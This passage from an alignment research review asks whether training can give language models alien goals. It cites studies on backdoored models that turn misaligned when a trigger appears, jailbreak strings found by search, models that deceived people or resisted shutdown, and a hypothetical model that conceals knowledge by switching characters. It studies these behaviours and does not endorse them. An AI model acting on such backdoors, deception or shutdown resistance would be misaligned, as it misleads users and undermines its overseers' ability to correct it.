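This gap matters because the two parts of a goal have separate costs. In terms of program length,

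bits for the whole goal ≤ bits for the objective + bits for the condition + a small overhead

When a model is trained to switch to German in response to a trigger, nearly all the information it has to learn is about the trigger. Such experiments suggest that if a model already had an alien objective, tying it to a nonsense phrase would take at most a few hundred more examples, so most of the difficulty would lie in instilling the objective.

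### Three meanings of "alien"

People call a goal alien for different reasons, and the resource claim and the reach claim fare differently in each case.

Some goals, such as filling the world with paperclips, are alien only because nobody holds them. Marks and colleagues report that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world for that purpose. Claims that depend on a model lacking a concept for its goal have little force here, because models have read about this goal so often.

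Other goals combine familiar concepts, but the model has no single concept for the combination. Examples are defending the dignity of inanimate objects and raising the number of sensor pairs in which both sensors read high or both read low. One might argue that most goals take few bits to specify because they can be built by combining concepts. At 20 bits per concept, 200 bits are enough to pick ten concepts, and a few more bits can specify how they fit together. That gives about 2^200 goals, far more than anyone could list.

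The argument works for goals that people would think to state, but not for most possible goals. Suppose a goal is just a list marking each of 1,000 situations as acceptable or not. There are 2^1,000 such goals, and descriptions of about 200 bits can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A short description also doesn't guarantee easy learning, as the experiments with fixed shuffles of English showed. So for combined goals, the resource claim probably holds to a degree that depends on how many of the model's existing computations still apply. There is little evidence for the reach claim.

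The most alien goals depend on a quantity that has no short description in human terms. The quantity might have no short description in any vocabulary, like a sum of 1,000 sensor readings with arbitrary weights. Specifying those weights might take 8,000 bits, which would fit in about 4,000 adapter parameters. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per answer, so learning all the weights exactly would take at least 8,000 answers, or about ten training steps of 768 answers each. Real training could be far slower, but neither storage nor the supply of information would prevent the model from learning the goal.

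Alternatively, the quantity might be simple in terms of a concept that no person has. We can't estimate how hard it would be to instill a goal based on that concept, because we can't write the concept down. Developers also couldn't deliberately train for such a goal unless they had a program that happened to measure it. If models acquire such goals, it will probably be by accident, and much of the disagreement about alien goals concerns how likely those accidents are.

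### The view that training selects human-like concepts

Some researchers expect training to pick out concepts or characters that the model already represents. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth (2020) bases this expectation on natural abstractions, which are concepts that summarize everything about a thing that matters to other things far away. For example, a tree's distant effects depend on its being a tree, not on the exact positions of its molecules. A system with limited memory needs such summaries to make predictions, so very different networks should arrive at similar ones. Many networks do represent "tree" with a single neuron or direction.

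Wentworth gives a 70 percent chance that systems trained to predict end up with a simple representation of human values. Later training could use this representation, because doing so would be an easy way to score well on data about what people want.

Such data reflects people's values only imperfectly, so a model might fit it better by learning how the developers collected it than by learning those values. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy for the model to work out the collection process but still good enough to point to human values, though he acknowledges there may be no level of noise that meets both requirements. He therefore puts the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent even if the representation exists, and at about 10 percent overall in the short term. On this argument, a ready-made concept makes a goal easier to instill but doesn't ensure that training will instill it rather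 than a goal that fits the data better.

Marks and colleagues similarly argue that pretraining teaches a model to portray characters with many different goals, and that later training can adapt this ability to whatever goals the developer wants. A person in a conversation could plausibly do nearly everything that developers train assistants to do. Marks and colleagues compare this reuse of characters to the way evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes.

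Proponents of the persona view also say that their argument might fail if developers train models on kinds of data that humans can't perceive, such as readings from industrial sensors, or have them directly operate hundreds of scattered factories. Reusing a character may then no longer be the easiest solution. A goal based on an undescribed pattern in a chemical plant's sensor readings would be such a case, so the persona view doesn't support a firm prediction about it.

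Backdoors are easier to explain on this view, since a trigger can switch between two characters the model already represents. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Emergent Misalignment*, discusses models that Betley and colleagues trained with a backdoor, so that they were broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present. The trigger was arbitrary, but it switched on a familiar villainous character.

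Marks and colleagues discuss meaningless strings that attackers find by searching for inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests, though they don't directly discuss planted backdoors. They doubt that the model is portraying an assistant who becomes more willing to help when it sees such a string. They think the string more likely disrupts the portrayal, much as getting an author drunk would change what a character says. If so, strange behavior in response to an unusual input doesn't necessarily show that the model has a strange goal.

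### The view that training yields foreign goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect training to produce goals the designers never intended, whatever concepts the model starts with. Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) quotes their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as predicting "a machine superintelligence with strange and alien preferences".

On the book's website, *If AIs are trained on human data* answers the objection that training on human text should make human goals more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it does, but say it doesn't help much. In their analogy, monkeys at typewriters are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* with its typos corrected than all of Shakespeare, but still have no realistic chance of producing either. They think that an AI's behavior comes from a complicated tangle of drives, and that human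 concepts may influence some of these drives but the result won't be what people meant by the words.

In terms of program length, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that specifying the goal we would want a superintelligence to have takes a very long program, even when the program can use the pretrained model. The measured program lengths don't test this claim, because they concern tasks such as word problems, where an answer is right or wrong and a score of 78 percent is useful. Their claim is about goals that a far more capable system would pursue to extremes, where small errors could matter enormously.

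Their use of "alien" is also broader than it first appears. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page on the same site, they discuss the direction inside a model that seems to represent goodness. They suspect that it differs from real goodness, perhaps by giving too much weight to social consensus. A goal based on that direction would consist entirely of human concepts and could be easy to instill. So even if goals without ready-made concepts turned out to be very hard to instill, that would not refute their position, because training could still produce a dangerous goal by combining familiar concepts in the wrong proportions.

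That page calls emergent misalignment a minor piece of good news. If bad behaviors go together, good ones may too, which could make relatively weak AIs more useful than the two had expected. Yudkowsky's first reaction, which Mowshowitz quotes, was more positive. He had not predicted the result and called it "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far", because it suggested that models were learning a single distinction between good and bad. The disadvantage he saw was that a model trained not to improve itself might turn bad in other ways if it began improving itself anyway.

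Yudkowsky and Soares, though, argue that having a concept of goodness doesn't show that a model's behavior comes from it. A little training can make a model profess either virtue or vice, so they focus on the machinery that selects which character appears. Neither page mentions backdoors, but the same reasoning would treat a trigger as another way to change which character appears.

Both views can therefore explain the results on backdoors and emergent misalignment. They differ mainly about more capable systems that have had much more training.

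Carlsmith takes a position between them. He thinks it quite plausible that a full understanding of current models would reveal strange motives, and some of their written reasoning gives him the impression of an alien mind. But he has yet to see an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal. Models that have deceived people or resisted shutdown have mostly done so for recognizable reasons, such as finishing a task, being helpful or playing a character. He also argues that alien motives need not be dangerous if they reliably lead a model to follow instructions and reject harmful options. Many image classifiers, for example, are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would.

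The lack of strange cases is only modest evidence for the selection view, because people may find it easier to notice and name motives they recognize, and a model with an odd goal might behave normally in most situations.

### Whether long reinforcement learning would add new concepts

The selection view is most vulnerable if training continues so long that the model's original concepts stop mattering much. Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts that current assistants behave like characters from human text but argues that this won't keep a superintelligence safe. No pretraining text comes from a superintelligence. A model that becomes one through reinforcement learning will need concepts nobody has written about, and its character will have to take a position on them.

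Bostock illustrates the problem by asking what a very virtuous version of Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge", where the nonsense words stand for things we have no concepts for. The model would have to extend its values to such things somehow, and Bostock expects training on programming and math problems to extend them differently from how people would extend their own.

Readers raised two objections to Bostock's post. One reader pointed out that people who made themselves much more intelligent would also have no examples to follow, so the problem isn't specific to language models. Another expected the motives reinforced throughout training to persist, since a model doesn't suddenly become a different character when it crosses some threshold of ability.

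There is some evidence that training can add abilities, and perhaps the concepts behind them. Networks have learned chess and Go starting from random weights, and Sun, Cao and colleagues' model eventually solved puzzles in an invented programming syntax. Marks and colleagues cite mixed results on how much fine-tuning can add to a pretrained model. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

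A model can learn a new concept without acquiring a new goal. A chess network, for example, may learn to recognize patterns that no player has named, but it uses them to win, which is a goal anyone can describe. For a new concept to become a goal in itself, training would have to reward the model for bringing about whatever the concept represents, and the model would have to keep bringing it about when doing so no longer served its original goal. We don't know how often long training would produce such a goal in a language model.

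Marks and colleagues expect much longer post-training to give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character. They had not noticed characters becoming a worse guide to models' behavior during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they present this as an impression. They also warn that current tools may make reused concepts easier to find than new ones, which would make the evidence from model internals look too favorable to their view.

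### Goals that the model does not represent

The reach claim seems to assume that a model needs a concept of whatever it pursues, but it may not need one. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The model could learn to switch to whichever character is most likely to keep a particular user talking. None of the characters would have engagement as a goal, and the model wouldn't need to represent it as one, but the model's behavior would still serve that goal.

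Deception could work in the same way. Suppose a pretrained model can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray Alice lying. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the 2024 Olympics come up, and Bob would be telling the truth. In that case, the system would conceal what it knows even though neither character intends to deceive anyone.

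Mechanisms like these make it easier for training to produce behavior that serves an alien objective. In the chemical plant, rules for adjusting particular valves might be enough. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be simple and to work poorly in situations unlike those in training. A model with only valve rules would probably fail at a plant with a different layout, whereas one that represented the quantity might work out new settings. A missing concept may therefore limit the range of situations in which a model can pursue a goal more than it limits training's ability to produce the behavior at all.

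Navigation experiments give a limited example of a model being drawn to an object it doesn't need for its task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes one square at a time, with the whole maze shown as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still collected the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its inefficient moves took it toward the key.

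In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent in the same maze without a key, though that difference could be due to chance.

The attraction to the key was weak and hardly alien, since the prompt explained what keys and doors do, and picking up a key usually helps in games. So the experiment shows that something other than the stated goal can influence a model's choices, but not that the influence can come from outside human concepts. Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's activations and found that they encoded a rough map of the maze, including the goal's location, non-linearly. A researcher who looked only for a single direction in the activations might have missed this map, and a search for an unfamiliar goal could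 fail in the same way.

### Preferences that do not drive behavior

Conversely, a model can state a consistent preference that has no effect on what it does. This matters because some of the apparent evidence for alien objectives comes from asking models to choose between outcomes. Their choices form consistent rankings, and some rankings include preferences that no developer intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

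Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings motivate models. They asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes in four areas: religions, animals, countries and government policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, such as 1,000 people from one country or 60 giant pandas. The researchers gave each outcome a utility, a number chosen so that the larger the gap between two outcomes, the more likely the model was to choose the one with the higher utility. These utilities predicted 94 percent of new choices on average, so the rankings were highly consistent.

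Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each piece of work had two prompts that differed only in the promised outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which of the two results was better without seeing the promised outcomes. This produced 8,400 comparisons.

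If the rankings worked as incentives, models should have written better when the prize was something they preferred. They didn't. The researchers also checked whether other changes to the prompt could affect quality:

| First prompt, compared with second | How often the first prompt's result won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, compared with a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best, compared with no such urging | 76.8% |
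| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2 percent is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. But urging the model to do its best helped in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could notice. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and the models produced no better work with 1,000 lives at stake than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

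However, models did worse work when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to oppose them, not based on the models' own rankings. In three of the four areas, by contrast, even the lower-ranked outcome saved lives. A model may therefore respond to consequences it has learned to avoid but not to differences between good ones. The models may also have had little reason to believe in the sponsor, and the study did not include the most capable models available.

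In another experiment, a model's preferences affected what it wrote even though nobody had asked it to choose. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant that Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant that it would help poison a city's water supply. When the model completed the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the experiment, it also favored the side of the coin that led to the more attractive task, while the pretrained model it came from usually gave both sides about equal probability. These tasks were among Claude's most and least preferred, and the least preferred presumably included harmful requests that it was trained to refuse.

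Together, the two experiments suggest that aversions developers train into a model can affect its behavior in many contexts, while preferences that only appear when someone asks about them may not. An odd ranking of nationalities is therefore weak evidence that training has given a model an alien objective.

The same caution applies to attempts to instill an alien objective. A model trained on the sensor pattern might consistently say that it prefers plants with more of the pattern but do nothing to produce it. To find out whether the model has the goal, researchers would have to give it control of the valves in an unfamiliar plant, never mention the pattern, and see whether it sacrifices another goal it was trained on, such as lower fuel use, to get more of the pattern.
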